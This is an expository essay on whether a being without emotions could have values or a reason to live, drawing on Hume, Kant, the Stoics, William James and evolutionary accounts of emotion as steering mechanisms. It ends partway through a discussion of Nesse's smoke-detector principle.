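# Whether a being needs emotions to have values and a point to its life

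## What is meant by emotions, goals, values and a point to life

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether a being without emotions could value anything or have any reason to go on living. Some hold that nothing could matter to such a being. Others reply that emotions are a biological mechanism for steering animals towards benefit and away from harm, and that a different mechanism could do the same. The disagreement is partly about words, because "emotion", "goal" and "value" each refer to several things that can occur separately.

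In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, lost a match to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Both tried to win, at least in the sense that each kept choosing moves that made winning more likely and adjusted when the other made that harder. *Robot says*, a 2018 essay by the philosopher Margaret Boden, argues that computers cannot care. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Three rules for any article on AI* (2018), she says that defeat devastated Kasparov, whereas the chess program Stockfish 8 felt no disappointment or humiliation when a stronger program, AlphaZero, trounced it. The New York Times' *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025) quotes her as saying that a computer's goals "are empty of feeling".

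Few people would dispute that about Deep Blue, but what follows from it is harder to settle. In *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2018*, Boden (2018) concluded that computers have no real goals, because caring rests on needs and computers have none. The philosopher Daniel Dennett sets a much lower bar. As Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance* explains, he counts anything as an "intentional system" if the most efficient way to predict its behaviour is to treat it as though it had beliefs and desires. Good chess computers pass that test, whether or not they "really" want anything.

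A thin definition of a goal, closer to Dennett's approach than to Boden's, makes it easier to separate whether a system has goals from whether it has emotions, values or a point to its life. On this definition, a goal is a state of affairs that a system acts to bring about, adjusting its actions when circumstances change. Deep Blue had a goal in this sense, but whether it had anything more is an open question.

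### Emotions, and affect more widely

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) illustrates a typical episode of fear with a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. The hiker appraises the bear as dangerous, the heart speeds up, the face changes, attention fixes on the bear, and the hiker feels an urge to run and finds the experience unpleasant. Theorists mostly agree on this list of parts but disagree about which ones an emotion must have, and neither philosophy nor psychology has a settled definition. A workable definition is that an emotion is a state, such as fear, joy or grief, that combines an appraisal of a situation, bodily change, a readiness to act and, usually, a feeling.

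Whether a being has emotions depends partly on how emotions are defined. If fear is an unpleasant feeling, then a being that feels nothing has no fear, however its body reacts and however it behaves. If fear is an urge to get away that interrupts everything else, a robot with the right kind of override might already have it. If emotions are judgements of value, as the Stoics held, then a being that judges things good or bad nearly has emotions already, and "values without emotions" begins to seem contradictory. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, modern defenders of the judgement view have to add a feeling or a motive, since a person can judge that something is bad and stay calm.

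Emotions are one kind of *affect*, which covers every state that is good or bad for its subject. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *On Valence*, also includes bodily pain, tiredness and discomfort. A toothache is therefore affect but not an emotion, and on many accounts moods aren't emotions either. Deonna, Tappolet and Teroni, in *Emotion, Philosophical Issues about*, distinguish moods from emotions because an emotion such as anger has an object, whereas it is unclear whether anyone can be grumpy *at* something. So a being without fear, joy or grief could still get toothache, and things would still go badly for it in an obvious way. A being with no affect at all is a much harder case.

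*Valence* is the positive or negative character of an affective state. Barlassina, in *Valence*, uses the word to mean only that an experience feels good, as elation does, or bad, as misery does. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, also counts as pleasure the reward signals about sugar and fat that the gut sends to structures deep in the brain, although the eater is not conscious of them. If that is right, valence can operate unconsciously, and *feeling*, the conscious experience of an affective state, is something additional. Some psychologists similarly distinguish having an emotion from feeling it, because body and behaviour can show signs of an emotion that the person gives no sign of feeling. Deonna and colleagues report that philosophers have been less willing to accept this distinction.

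### From being moved to wanting

*Motivation* is whatever moves a being to act, felt or not. It often comes with affect, but each can occur without the other. Someone relieved that a medical test came back clear feels pleasure but has nothing left to do about the result, and a reader who pities Anna Karenina cannot help her. The philosopher David Chalmers observes in *Sentience and Moral Status* that people do many mundane things that bring them no pleasure and involve no affect. Locking the front door is a fair example. Motivation can also lack a goal. Somebody who paces the corridor outside an operating theatre is usually not trying to bring anything about.

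*Desire* is the slipperiest word in the group, because different theories build different things into it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) has the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will tend to make herself some, she finds the thought of tea pleasant and the lack of it unpleasant, and tea strikes her as a good idea. Philosophers have tried making each of these the essence of wanting, and one theory appeals to something Nora would never notice:

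- Action-based theories, the most widely held: to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about.
- Pleasure-based theories: to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so, and displeasure when it seems not to be.
- Good-based theories: to desire something is to believe that it is good or, in another version, for it to appear good.
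- Learning-based theories: to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, an unconscious process in which the brain's dopamine system plays the central part.

According to the action-based theory, Deep Blue plausibly wanted to win if it had something like beliefs about its moves. According to the pleasure-based theory, it wanted nothing. The learning-based theory implies that a creature that could neither move nor feel might still have desires if it could represent things and learn in the right way. Whether a being without feelings could have desires therefore depends on which theory of desire one accepts.

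On most of these theories, a person can have a desire without a corresponding goal. Someone can wish never to have been born, or want pi to be a rational number, though no action would serve either wish. Defenders of the action-based theory sometimes reply that these are only wishes, not true desires. Carruthers distinguishes desires from goals for a different reason. On that view, to want something is to picture it, or picture doing it, in a way that is already partly pleasant, and a goal alone doesn't include that pleasure.

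### Valuing something, and its being valuable

To *value* something is to treat it as important or worth pursuing for its own sake. Wanting something is not enough to value it, since someone with a mosquito bite wants to scratch it but does not think that scratching is important. This definition is deliberately loose, and the philosopher Samuel Scheffler has a stricter one with four conditions. *Valuing and Believing Valuable* (Kubala 2017) explains them using the example of opera. People who value going to the opera believe that it is valuable. They are prone to emotions about it, such as ecstasy at the finale or disappointment when bad weather cancels a performance. They experience those emotions as appropriate, and they treat facts about opera as reasons for action when they decide what to do.

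Two of Scheffler's four conditions mention emotions, so accepting his account means accepting that a being without emotions values nothing. Chalmers resists this, because a conscious being with goals but no affect might judge that advancing science is important and organise its life around doing so. He allows that one could reserve the word "care" for states that involve feeling, but says that what this being does still "seems to count as a sort of valuing". The loose definition is the better starting point because it leaves open whether valuing requires emotions.

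Kubala focuses mainly on the difference between valuing something and believing it valuable, and holds that each can occur without the other. A person can judge that the Icelandic sagas are valuable but have no emotional or practical investment in them. This is not irrational, because people can recognise far more worthwhile things than they have the time or emotional capacity to care about. Conversely, a viewer can look forward to a trashy television show, be upset if the network cancelled it, and find those reactions fitting, yet still refuse to call the show good. Kubala concludes that valuing something requires Scheffler's emotional conditions but not his first condition, the belief that the thing is valuable.

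Valuing something differs from its being valuable, so people who value the sagas or the show could be wrong about their worth. Because of this distinction, the slogan that nothing would matter without emotions can be read in two ways. It could mean that nothing would matter *to* a being without emotions, or that nothing would be worth anything in a universe without them. The second claim is much stronger and needs its own defence. One prominent theory analyses good things as the fitting objects of positive emotions. But even on that theory, a piece of music might be good although a particular listener has no emotions to direct at it.

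Something may also be valuable without being good *for* anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but does the painting no good. *Well-being* is how well a life goes for the one living it. A case of Derek Parfit's suggests that this is distinct from getting what one wants. He imagined a free and plentiful drug that causes a very strong desire for itself every morning. Taking it gives no pleasure, but going without it causes severe suffering. An addict could satisfy that desire every day for decades, and it is hard to see how the addiction would have made the life any better. Well-being also seems distinct from getting what one values. John Rawls imagined a brilliant Harvard mathematician whose overriding desire is to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. Even if she values the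 counting for its own sake, knows her alternatives and succeeds, philosophers disagree about whether that life is the best one for her.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007) treats *meaning in life* as a value that a person's life can have for its own sake, to a greater or lesser degree, and that is conceptually distinct from happiness. Van Gogh's life arguably gained meaning from the reception of his paintings after his death, when he could no longer benefit. Mother Teresa's life, as stereotypically portrayed, gained meaning because she gave up her own interests. Everyday talk of "a point to life" covers both meaning in this sense and having a reason to carry on. These may not be the same thing, since someone whose life has little meaning can still have plenty of reason to carry on.

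### What "needed" could mean

The *necessity claim* is that a being without emotions could have no values and no point to its life. On this view, such a being might perceive, calculate and pursue goals as efficiently as anyone, but nothing would matter to it.

The *steering account* is that emotions exist because they guided ancestral organisms towards what helped them survive and reproduce. *Emotion*, an older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes them as adaptations that solve basic problems facing organisms. An objection to the necessity claim based on this account needs the further premise that something other than emotion could do the steering.

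How far the two positions conflict, even with that premise in place, depends on the sense in which values or a worthwhile life need emotions. There are at least four:

- Emotions are the usual cause of valuing in humans.
- No being could learn what to value without them.
- They are part of what valuing is, so that a state with no emotion in it does not count as valuing, however it guides behaviour.
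- They are what makes a life worth living.

A defender of the steering account can accept, and would expect, that emotions are the usual cause of human valuing. Carruthers gives pleasure and displeasure a role in nearly all human decisions. People imagine doing something, valuation networks in the brain respond to the imagined outcome with some degree of pleasure or displeasure, and that response influences the choice. This is roughly what one would expect if evolution had built affect to guide behaviour. It does not settle how a being with a different history might come to value things.

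Views conflict on whether a being needs emotions to learn what is valuable. *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value* (Svavarsdóttir 2020) describes the standard way to find out whether something has basic value, which is to get clear on what it is like and then see whether one responds to it emotionally and motivationally. If nothing could replace that response, a being without emotions could never begin to find out what has basic value. Anyone who thinks another mechanism could provide all of a being's guidance, including how it learns what to pursue, has to deny that the response is irreplaceable. That denial is at least intelligible on Carruthers's view that pleasure carries information about adaptive value, since information can often be conveyed in more than one way. Whether this information can be is partly an empirical question.

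Emotion could still be part of what valuing is, even if emotions evolved to guide behavior. A taste for sweetness presumably evolved because it led animals to calories, but nobody concludes that a feeding tube delivers sweetness because it delivers calories. Likewise, if valuing is partly made of emotion, some other mechanism might provide all the same guidance without any valuing. To show otherwise, a critic needs an argument about what valuing consists of, and the evolutionary origin of emotions does not supply one.

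The steering account also doesn't bear directly on what makes a life worth living. The 2018 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry begins with the claim that emotions "are what make life worth living and sometimes worth ending". The steering account concerns *fitness*, an organism's success in passing on its genes, and a salmon that dies after spawning has done well by that measure whatever its last days were like. Someone can accept this account in full and still think that a life without joy or grief would be empty. They can also think that emotions matter a great deal to how good a life is without treating them as part of valuing. Chalmers, for example, thinks that a conscious being without affect could have values of a sort, but he certainly wouldn't choose to become one, because its experience would be so much poorer than a typical human's.

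## The argument that nothing would matter without emotions

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster writes in *Alchemies of the Mind* (1998) that emotions matter because "if we did not have them nothing else would matter". He adds that creatures without emotions would have no reason to live and no reason to kill themselves either. So on his view, such a life would be neither good nor bad to the creature living it. Jesse Prinz writes in *Gut Reactions* (2004), a philosophical book on emotion, that without emotion there is only "dull movement, reflex, and routine". The philosopher Robert Solomon gave emotions an even larger role. According to the Kirkus Reviews review of his book *The Passions* (1976), he held that emotions are value judgements with which people structure their subjective world and so make their lives meaningful, and that reason is just the passions thinking.

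These are statements more than arguments. William James comes closer to an argument in *The Sick Soul*, a chapter of *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902). He asks his readers to imagine suddenly losing all the emotion the world inspires in them, and to picture the world by itself, without their "favorable or unfavorable, hopeful or apprehensive comment". He thinks this is almost impossible, but says that in such a world nothing would be more important than anything else, and no event would have any significance. He concludes that whatever value or meaning the world seems to have comes from the mind of the person looking at it. His main example is love, which he says transforms the beloved as sunrise transforms Mont Blanc from a corpse-like grey to pink, and which nobody can reason themselves into.

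James's thought experiment can't tell us about a being that judges things good or bad but feels nothing. It removes every "favorable or unfavorable" comment along with the emotion, and a judgement that something is good is a favourable comment. Without such judgements, nothing would outrank anything else. James also asks readers to imagine losing their emotions suddenly. Someone who loses their sight overnight will struggle in their own kitchen, but people blind from birth cook well. Similarly, a lack of emotion might disable a mind that has always relied on it, but not one that developed without it.

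His main real-life example has a different problem, because Tolstoy was depressed but still had plenty of emotion. At about fifty, Tolstoy found that life had lost all meaning for him, although he was healthy, famous and happily married. But he also feared life, hid a rope so that he would not hang himself, and longed for God.

Taken literally, Elster's claim that nothing would matter without emotions is false. He grants that intense thirst, pain and the euphoria of cocaine can be as urgent as any emotion, but sets them apart from emotions because they do less to connect people with one another. A creature with pain and no emotions would therefore have something that mattered to it a great deal, and if the pain were severe and permanent, it might well have a reason for suicide. The claim worth debating is that nothing would matter to a being without *affect*, and the argument for the necessity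 claim is strongest if "emotion" has that wider meaning throughout.

### The argument in four steps

Spelled out, the reasoning behind these statements goes roughly like this:

1. To value anything is to rank some outcomes above others.
2. Reasoning about facts cannot supply the ranking.
3. Only emotion can supply it.
4. So a being without emotion values nothing.

Strictly, (4) follows from (1) and (3) alone. Premise (2) is meant to support (3) by ruling out reason, the most obvious alternative to emotion. That works only if reason and emotion are the only two candidates.

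Premise (1) is plausible if it means that valuing *involves* ranking. A mother may refuse to rank one of her children above the other, but she still ranks their being safe above their being hurt. A defender of this argument can't claim that ranking is all there is to valuing, though. Deep Blue ranked millions of chess positions, so if ranking were enough, it valued some of them, and (4) would be false.

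The natural reply is that Deep Blue's rankings didn't count because none of the outcomes mattered to it, and that may be right. But if (1) is about ranking outcomes *as mattering*, then (3) amounts to the claim that only emotion can make outcomes matter, which is very nearly the conclusion. The argument therefore depends mostly on (3), which needs support that doesn't already assume emotions are necessary.

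### Whether reasoning can rank anything

The classic defence of (2) comes from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume divides reasoning into two kinds. One deals with abstract relations, as in arithmetic. A merchant adds up an account only because he wants to know what sum will pay the debt. The other deals with causes and effects, but nobody cares that one thing leads to another if they are indifferent to both. Hume concludes that reasoning can direct an impulse towards its object, but the impulse itself comes from the prospect of pain or pleasure.

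Hume's second argument is that passions cannot conflict with reason because they don't represent anything. A belief can be false because it is a kind of copy of how things are, but he thinks a man's anger no more refers to something beyond itself than his being over five feet tall does. A passion can go against reason only in the loose sense that it may rest on a false belief or lead someone to choose means that won't work. Hume therefore makes his notorious claim that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than get a scratch on one finger is not going against reason.

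This argument is hard to resist when it concerns ordinary facts, such as what will pay a debt. But it supports (2) less directly than it seems to, because Hume is explaining what moves people, while (2) is about what ranks outcomes. A reader might judge the Icelandic sagas better than most books but, as in Kubala's example, not be invested in them. That reader has a ranking but no motive. A Humean will probably reply that the ranking originally came from emotion, if only from other people's enthusiasm. Perhaps it did, but Hume's argument about motivation does not show this.

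Hume's argument also assumes that there are no facts about what is good or what one ought to do. If there are such facts, and a being can discover them by reasoning, then it can also rank outcomes by reasoning. Immanuel Kant is the most influential philosopher to have thought that people can work out what they ought to do by reason, without help from feeling.

Kant's view is more complicated than this suggests. Alix Cohen's *A Kantian Account of Emotions as Feelings* quotes a remark from his lectures on metaphysics. If pleasure and displeasure were taken away from all rational beings, human or otherwise, Kant said, "everything would be the same to them", because objects would have no way of affecting them. Such beings could know as much about the world as anyone and care about none of it. That sounds just like James. But Kant also held that the moral law comes from reason and binds people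 whatever they want, and that recognising this law can move them to act.

The link between the two views is a feeling that Kant called respect. Cohen, in *Kant on Moral Feelings, Moral Desires and the Cultivation of Virtue*, contrasts it with an ordinary desire. A person sees a gin and tonic, feels pleasure at the thought of drinking it, and so comes to want it. Respect is instead a feeling produced by reason, after the person recognizes the moral law. It hurts because the law gets in the way of what the person wants, but it is also pleasant because the person becomes aware of being free to act independently of those wants.

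Kant scholars disagree about what the feeling of respect does. Cohen thinks people have only one source of motivation, the capacity for feeling, and that it works the same way in moral and non-moral choices. She can point to a passage in which Kant says that in every choice, a person moves from thinking of an action to doing it through pleasure or displeasure. Andrews Reath, whose rival reading Cohen discusses, holds that the will responds directly to reason, so respect is not a separate source of motivation.

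On either reading, Kant's view contradicts (2), because the moral law makes keeping a promise better than breaking it even if nobody feels anything. Whether it also contradicts (4) depends on whether Reath or Cohen is right about respect. If Reath is right, a being without feelings could perhaps act from duty, and it is hard to deny that this would be valuing something. If Cohen is right, the same being would know its duty but never do it. Even on Reath's reading, the example is narrow, since duty might give such a being a reason not to lie but little reason to take up the cello. All of this depends on Kant's claim that reason alone can produce a moral law, which followers of Hume deny.

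### Desires, built-in goals and calm passions

A simpler objection is to (3). Rankings might come from something that is neither reasoning nor emotion, such as a plain desire, or a goal that evolution or an engineer built in. Someone who locks the front door at night ranks a locked door above an unlocked one, usually without feeling anything. Elster (1989) allowed for something close to this in *Nuts and Bolts for the Social Sciences*, which describes people who lack strong emotions and who may get what they want, though "they do not want very much". This description concerns how much such people want, and it gives no reason to think that they would want nothing if their emotions were weaker still.

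Hume provides the best material for this objection, which is a problem for anyone who relies on him for (2). Besides violent passions such as rage and terror, he recognised calm ones, including benevolence, kindness to children, the love of life and a general appetite for what is good. He says that these produce little emotion, and that people know them more by their effects than by how they feel and often mistake them for reason. In *Of the causes of the violent passions*, he adds that a passion's influence on the will does not depend on its violence. Once a passion has become a settled principle of action, it usually causes no noticeable agitation. A woman who has visited her brother in a care home every Sunday for twenty years may feel nothing in particular on the drive there, and still arrange the rest of her week around her visits.

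Hume's list of calm passions includes the love of life. If it can keep people going with hardly any felt emotion, then Elster is too quick to say that creatures without emotion would have no reason for living. But that would still be some emotion, and Hume insists that the calm passions are real passions.

Defenders of (3) can reply that desire is itself affective, so anyone who appeals to desire is also appealing to emotion. Hume and Kant both give them some support. In *Of liberty and necessity*, Hume lists desire and aversion alongside grief, joy, hope and fear as passions that arise immediately from pain or pleasure. In a passage that Cohen quotes, Kant says that he does not want what gives him no pleasure. On the pleasure-based theory of desire, desire is linked to pleasure by definition.

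Colin McGinn, in *Emotion and Logic*, extends the reply to reasoning. He argues that people reason for a purpose, so reasoning needs a motive, such as a love of truth or the pleasure of doing it well. He therefore suspects that Spock, the supposedly emotionless science officer in *Star Trek*, has quite a rich emotional life, centred on science and chess. But McGinn gives very little argument for moving from "needs a motive" to "has an emotion", and the dispute is about whether there can be motives without emotion. He also sets aside the possibility of a completely unemotional logic machine, because he is asking about conscious living beings.

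Whether the reply works depends on what makes a desire affective. If a desire is affective simply because it moves someone to act, (3) is safe but nearly trivial. The being without emotion in (4) is then a being without any motivation, and hardly anyone thought such a being valued things. If a desire is instead affective because it involves something pleasant or unpleasant, (3) is a substantial claim, and the locked door and the Sunday visits count against it, at least as a claim about the moment of acting.

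A defender can still argue that we should look beyond what the woman feels when she acts. She would be distraught if the care home rang with bad news. Her calm is what caring about someone is like when nothing is wrong, and a visitor who could *never* be upset about her brother would not really care about him. This is a good reply, and it fits Scheffler's view that valuing something includes being prone to emotions about it. It means that calm passions in humans are not clear cases of valuing without affect. But it leaves open whether the woman's proneness to distress is part of valuing her brother or only accompanies it in humans. Studies of patients with emotions blunted by brain damage offer some evidence about this.

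### The Stoic sage

People have also tried to live without emotion on purpose. The Stoics, a school of philosophers founded in Athens around 300 BC, were the most prominent ancient advocates of putting reason above the passions, according to G. J. Mattey's notes on *Of the influencing motives of the will*. Chrysippus, the school's third head, wanted to get rid of nearly all emotions. In *The Case for and against Eradication of Emotion*, Richard Sorabji argues that many of the obvious objections to Chrysippus fail, though he would not himself give up the love between parent and child.

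The Stoic Chrysippus thought an emotion consists of a judgement that something good or bad is present or coming, and a judgement that a certain inner reaction to it, such as a kind of contraction in distress, is appropriate. But the Stoics thought that only character is good or bad, and that everything else is "indifferent", including money, health and the survival of one's children. On their view, nearly every emotion therefore involves a mistake. They also thought people could not keep just the pleasant emotions, because anyone who delights in getting what they want is open to anxiety about losing it. Epictetus, a later Stoic, thought that even family love was unreliable for this reason, and said that a father and son who both wanted the same piece of land would come to wish each other dead.

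The early Christian writer Lactantius objected that this programme would remove all motivation, which is close to Elster's worry. As Sorabji explains, the Stoics had a two-part answer. First, anyone can pursue an indifferent thing while seeing it as indifferent, which the Stoics called *selection*. Someone can pursue health wholeheartedly, for example, and not be disappointed if it fails to come. The Stoic Antipater even defined the goal of life as doing everything in one's power to obtain the things that nature makes people pursue. Second, the sage, the Stoics' ideal of a perfectly wise person, sees good things as good and bad things as bad, and so has *eupatheiai*, or "good feelings", usually listed as joy, caution and a reasonable kind of wishing.

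A person of this sort need not be listless. Sorabji mentions ancient statues that show the early Stoics completely intent on their reasoning and teaching, whereas the early Epicureans look so tranquil that their faces seem almost vacant.

The Stoic sage still feels joy, which is a feeling in the ordinary sense. The Stoics could deny that joy is an emotion only because they had defined emotions as mistakes. Selection is a better candidate for a counterexample, since it ranks health above sickness without emotion, apparently because of built-in natural goals. But the Stoics insisted that health is not a good, so someone who merely selects it does not value it for its own sake. The sage values only good character in that way, and the Stoics tied the good feelings to good character. It is suggestive that a school so hostile to emotion still linked feeling to the one thing it considered worth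 having for its own sake.

Aristotle thought it absurd to imagine gods paying back deposits or facing danger, and concluded that they must spend their time in contemplation. Sorabji takes such ancient descriptions of the gods to show that the circumstances of human life make emotion seem inevitable. That is a fair point about fear and anger, since a god has nothing to be afraid of. But Aristotle also calls the gods supremely happy, so he does not imagine them as indifferent to their own lives.

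In Philosophy Now's *The Heart Has Its Reasons*, Joel Marks, a modern defender of dispassion, recalls that one of his doctoral advisers jokingly called him a "passionate proponent of eliminating emotion from the good life". The joke is difficult for a defender of dispassion to answer, because anyone who really cares about being free of emotion seems to have at least one emotion left.

### Whether emotions detect value or create it

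If people love things because they are already valuable, emotions detect value, and something else might be able to detect it instead. If things are valuable because people love them, emotions are the source of value, and nothing would have value without them.

The best argument for the detector view is that people think their emotions can be right or wrong about things. A man who learns that a lump is harmless stops being afraid and thinks there was never anything to fear. Grief is a stronger example. If grief were what made a friend's death bad, a pill that stopped the grief would also stop the death from being bad. Most people would think the death was just as bad after the pill. The sociologist Margaret Archer (2004) makes a related criticism of Elster in *Emotions as Commentaries on Human Concerns*. She observes that people have long called emotions the salt of life, but salt has to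 flavour something else. In her view, emotions are commentaries on the things people care about. People learn from them how much they care and how they are doing, but the concerns themselves cannot be reduced to feelings about them.

If emotions are detectors of what matters, people have already tried to replace them. Epictetus sent his pupils out at dawn to apply a rule about what matters to each agitating thing they saw. On Cohen's reading of Kant, feelings let people sense how their activity is going, much as a sense of left and right helps someone find their way around a dark room. She allows that self-reflection could in principle do this instead, but thinks it would be laborious and never-ending, and doubts it would be reliable. If those doubts are mistaken, she can claim only that feelings are the most efficient way to keep track, so something else could still replace them.

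A substitute for emotions might still fall short in two ways. First, a being without emotions might depend on beings that have them, just as someone with no sense of humour could learn to predict very accurately which jokes are funny, but only by studying people who laugh. Second, detecting value is different from valuing, so the substitute might leave the being as unmoved as Kubala's reader is by the sagas.

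The case for emotions as the source of value begins with the variation that James noticed. Two people can agree on every fact about a man when only one of them is in love with him, and it would be odd to say that the other has overlooked something. This view also explains why people are so rarely indifferent to what they value, which is puzzling if value is just another feature of the world to notice. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, Hume gives reason a large share in moral judgement, because only reason can show which qualities and actions are useful. But he thinks moral judgement also needs another faculty, which he calls taste. He says that reason discovers objects as they are, while taste raises "a new creation" by "gilding or staining all natural objects" with colours borrowed from sentiment.

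Peter Millican (2020), in *Hume's Two Enquiries*, cautions against relying too heavily on that phrase, because it comes from a paragraph meant to distinguish what reason does from what taste does. But Hume's claim that a passion copies nothing supports the same conclusion as the phrase, since if the claim is true, passions are poorly suited to detecting anything.

The source view does not have to make value arbitrary, either. *The Nature of Morals Founded on the Human Fabric* explains that Hume traced moral principles to the human fabric, the make-up people share, and still expected those principles to be universal. Defenders of the source view can also answer the pill case by saying that people judge the pill by the feelings they have now, which include a desire not to become indifferent to their friends. The detector view handles the case more simply, but the case doesn't refute the source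 view.

The claim that nothing could replace emotion as the source of value also depends on an assumption about which part of an emotion creates value. In Solomon's view, emotions give life meaning because they are value judgements. If making the judgement is enough for having the emotion, then a being that made the right judgements but felt nothing would still have emotions, and its life could be as meaningful as anyone's. On that reading, Solomon's view doesn't support the claim that an unfeeling being values nothing.

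That view requires feeling itself to make things matter, which is a natural way to read James. If he is right, no detector or set of built-in goals could make anything matter to a being that felt nothing. It could still learn that a child's death is terrible for the parents, because their feelings have made it so, but the death would not matter to the being itself.

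## Emotions as mechanisms that steer organisms

William James asked what would be left of the world if people lost their emotions. Evolutionary psychologists ask why animals have emotions in the first place. Their answer, the steering account, is that emotions are mechanisms that steer organisms. Anyone who thinks something else could replace emotions needs to know what function they serve.

Suppose some impala in a herd run from a rustle in the grass slightly sooner than the others, and tend to pass this jumpiness on to their young. The jumpy ones lose a little grazing time every day, but lions catch fewer of them. If avoiding lions helps them more than the lost grazing hurts them, they leave more offspring on average, and over many generations the herd becomes jumpier without any impala needing to understand why running is a good idea.

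Tooby and Cosmides (2008), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of the Emotions*, note that animals can often increase their fitness by risking their lives for offspring or other relatives. They describe an emotion as a bet. Running away in terror or vomiting in disgust worked best on average for human ancestors in a certain kind of situation, though it may go badly on any one occasion. Selection could shape such a response only if the situation kept recurring, had recognisable cues, and was one where mistakes greatly reduced fitness.

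Tooby and Cosmides think only some features of emotional life are adaptations. They count sexual jealousy as one, but think extreme shyness is probably random variation and the physical damage done by stress is arguably a side effect of a system for fighting and fleeing.

### Fear of a predator

Tooby and Cosmides theorise that the human mind contains many specialised "programs", mechanisms that each take in information and turn it into a response. There are programs for sleeping, finding food, choosing a mate and recognising faces, among other things. These programs can interfere with each other. For example, it would be disastrous to fall asleep while a lion was approaching. Tooby and Cosmides think emotions evolved to solve this problem, and they define an emotion as a program that coordinates the others by switching some on, switching some off and adjusting the rest.

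Their main example is a person alone at night who may have a predator nearby. A creak or a rustle in the dark can be enough of a cue. A mechanism that monitors for such cues registers a possible ambush and sends a signal to the other programs, and several things then change at about the same time:

- Attention: faint sounds become much clearer, and it takes less evidence to treat one of them as a footstep.
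- Goals: safety outranks everything else. Hunger, thirst and pain fade, and so do worries about tomorrow.
- Memory: the person tries to recall useful things, such as the way to a tree they once climbed. A cupboard or a branch suddenly stands out as a hiding place.
- Physiology: adrenalin surges, blood leaves the digestive tract, and the heart speeds up for flight or slows down for keeping still.
- Action: hiding, running, fighting back or freezing becomes likelier, depending on the threat. Whether the person freezes or bolts may depend on whether the lion seems to have seen them.

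Very few items on this list are feelings. Tooby and Cosmides, like some others, distinguish having an emotion from feeling it, so they leave feeling out of their definition. They regard the function of conscious awareness as an unsolved problem.

Physiologists have studied the bodily changes for about a century, and psychologists have written extensively about how animals learn to fear things. The idea that a single program produces all these changes is more speculative. Tooby and Cosmides infer it mainly from how well the changes fit together as a response to a predator.

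### Keeping track of other people

Fear acts within seconds, while guilt and gratitude seem to work more slowly, by changing how much weight one person gives to another's welfare. To explain this, Tooby and Cosmides propose that the brain stores and updates a large set of quantities, which they call *internal regulatory variables*. Each variable gets its meaning from the mechanisms that set it and the decisions it affects. These variables are not beliefs or desires, and people are usually unaware of them.

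One example is the kinship index, the brain's estimate of how closely related another person is. Nobody can see genes, so the brain relies on cues. An older child can see their mother caring for a new baby, which is a very good sign that the baby is a sibling. A younger child couldn't have seen the older one as a newborn, so their brain relies on how many years the two spent growing up together. A high index makes people more willing to make sacrifices for the other person and more disgusted at the thought of sex with them.

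Sznycer, Cosmides and Tooby, in *Adaptationism Carves Emotions at Their Functional Joints*, report that these cues affect both reactions even among people who know they are not genetically related. For example, a woman can know that her brother was adopted and still find the idea of sleeping with him revolting. The finding is good evidence that the index is not just a belief about who is related to whom.

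On this theory, guilt corrects a weight that has turned out to be wrong. Tooby and Cosmides imagine a hunter-gatherer woman who thinks her sister can safely manage without her for a while, then discovers that her sister has been starving and is desperately ill. She had evidently been giving her sister's needs too little weight. Feeling guilty takes up time and attention that she could spend fetching food. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that this time is useful because the feeling is itself the process of working out new weights. They have much better evidence for the kinship index than for this account of what feeling is for.

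The theory may also explain why the woman calmly visits her brother every Sunday. A stored weight on his welfare could guide how she plans her week, and emotion would arise only when something threatened him or the weight needed changing.

### Situations rather than functions

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse agrees that emotions are adaptations to recurring situations. In *Evolutionary explanations of emotions* (1990), he matched different kinds of fear to different kinds of threat, happiness and sadness to favourable and unfavourable conditions, and the social emotions to the problems that arise when people exchange favours.

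But Nesse warns against assigning one function to each emotion. He writes on his website that many emotions have several functions, and that several emotions often share a function. He calls the opposite assumption "tacit creationism". In *Tacit Creationism in Emotion Research*, he argues that researchers who know nobody designed the emotions still treat them like parts of a machine, each with its own purpose. Emotions evolved from earlier emotions and separated only partly, so they have blurred edges. He compares them to blues, jazz and rock and roll, which developed out of one another and still influence one another. Anyone can recognise a typical blues song, but it would be silly to insist on an exact number of musical styles. Nesse thinks the long debate about whether there are four, six or thirteen basic emotions is hopeless for the same reason.

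Tooby and Cosmides trust the comparison with engineering more than Nesse does. They see no reason to expect emotions to be less well engineered than the eye, at least for the problems ancestral humans faced. If they are right, each emotion should have its own recognisable pattern of changes in mind and body, whereas the patterns should overlap and vary if Nesse is right. He gives the example of depression, which tends to bring crying and a desire for support after the loss of a person, but guilt, pessimism and fatigue after a failure.

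That example doesn't settle much, because Tooby and Cosmides could reply that "depression" is one word for two emotions. Still, Nesse's view fits better with evolution, which usually produces new traits by modifying old ones. If Nesse is right, an emotion would also be harder to replace, because a substitute would have to do several jobs.

### The smoke-detector principle

Nesse's best-known contribution explains why fear so often seems excessive. An animal hears a noise that might be a predator and has to flee or stay. Suppose that flight costs 200 units of energy and always works, and that an attack costs an animal that stays 20,000 units. The costs are then as follows:

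| | Predator there | No predator |
|---|---|---|
| Animal flees | 200 | 200 |
| Animal stays | 20,000 | 0 |

An animal that flees loses 200 whether or not there is a predator, while one that stays loses an average of 20,000 multiplied by the probability that the noise came from a predator. So fleeing is better whenever that probability is greater than 200 divided by 20,000, or 1%. In general, an animal should respond whenever *p* is greater than *C*/*H*, where *p* is the probability of harm, *C* is what the animal loses by responding and *H* is the harm that the response averts. If flight prevented only half of the harm, *H* would be 10,000 and the threshold would rise to 2%.

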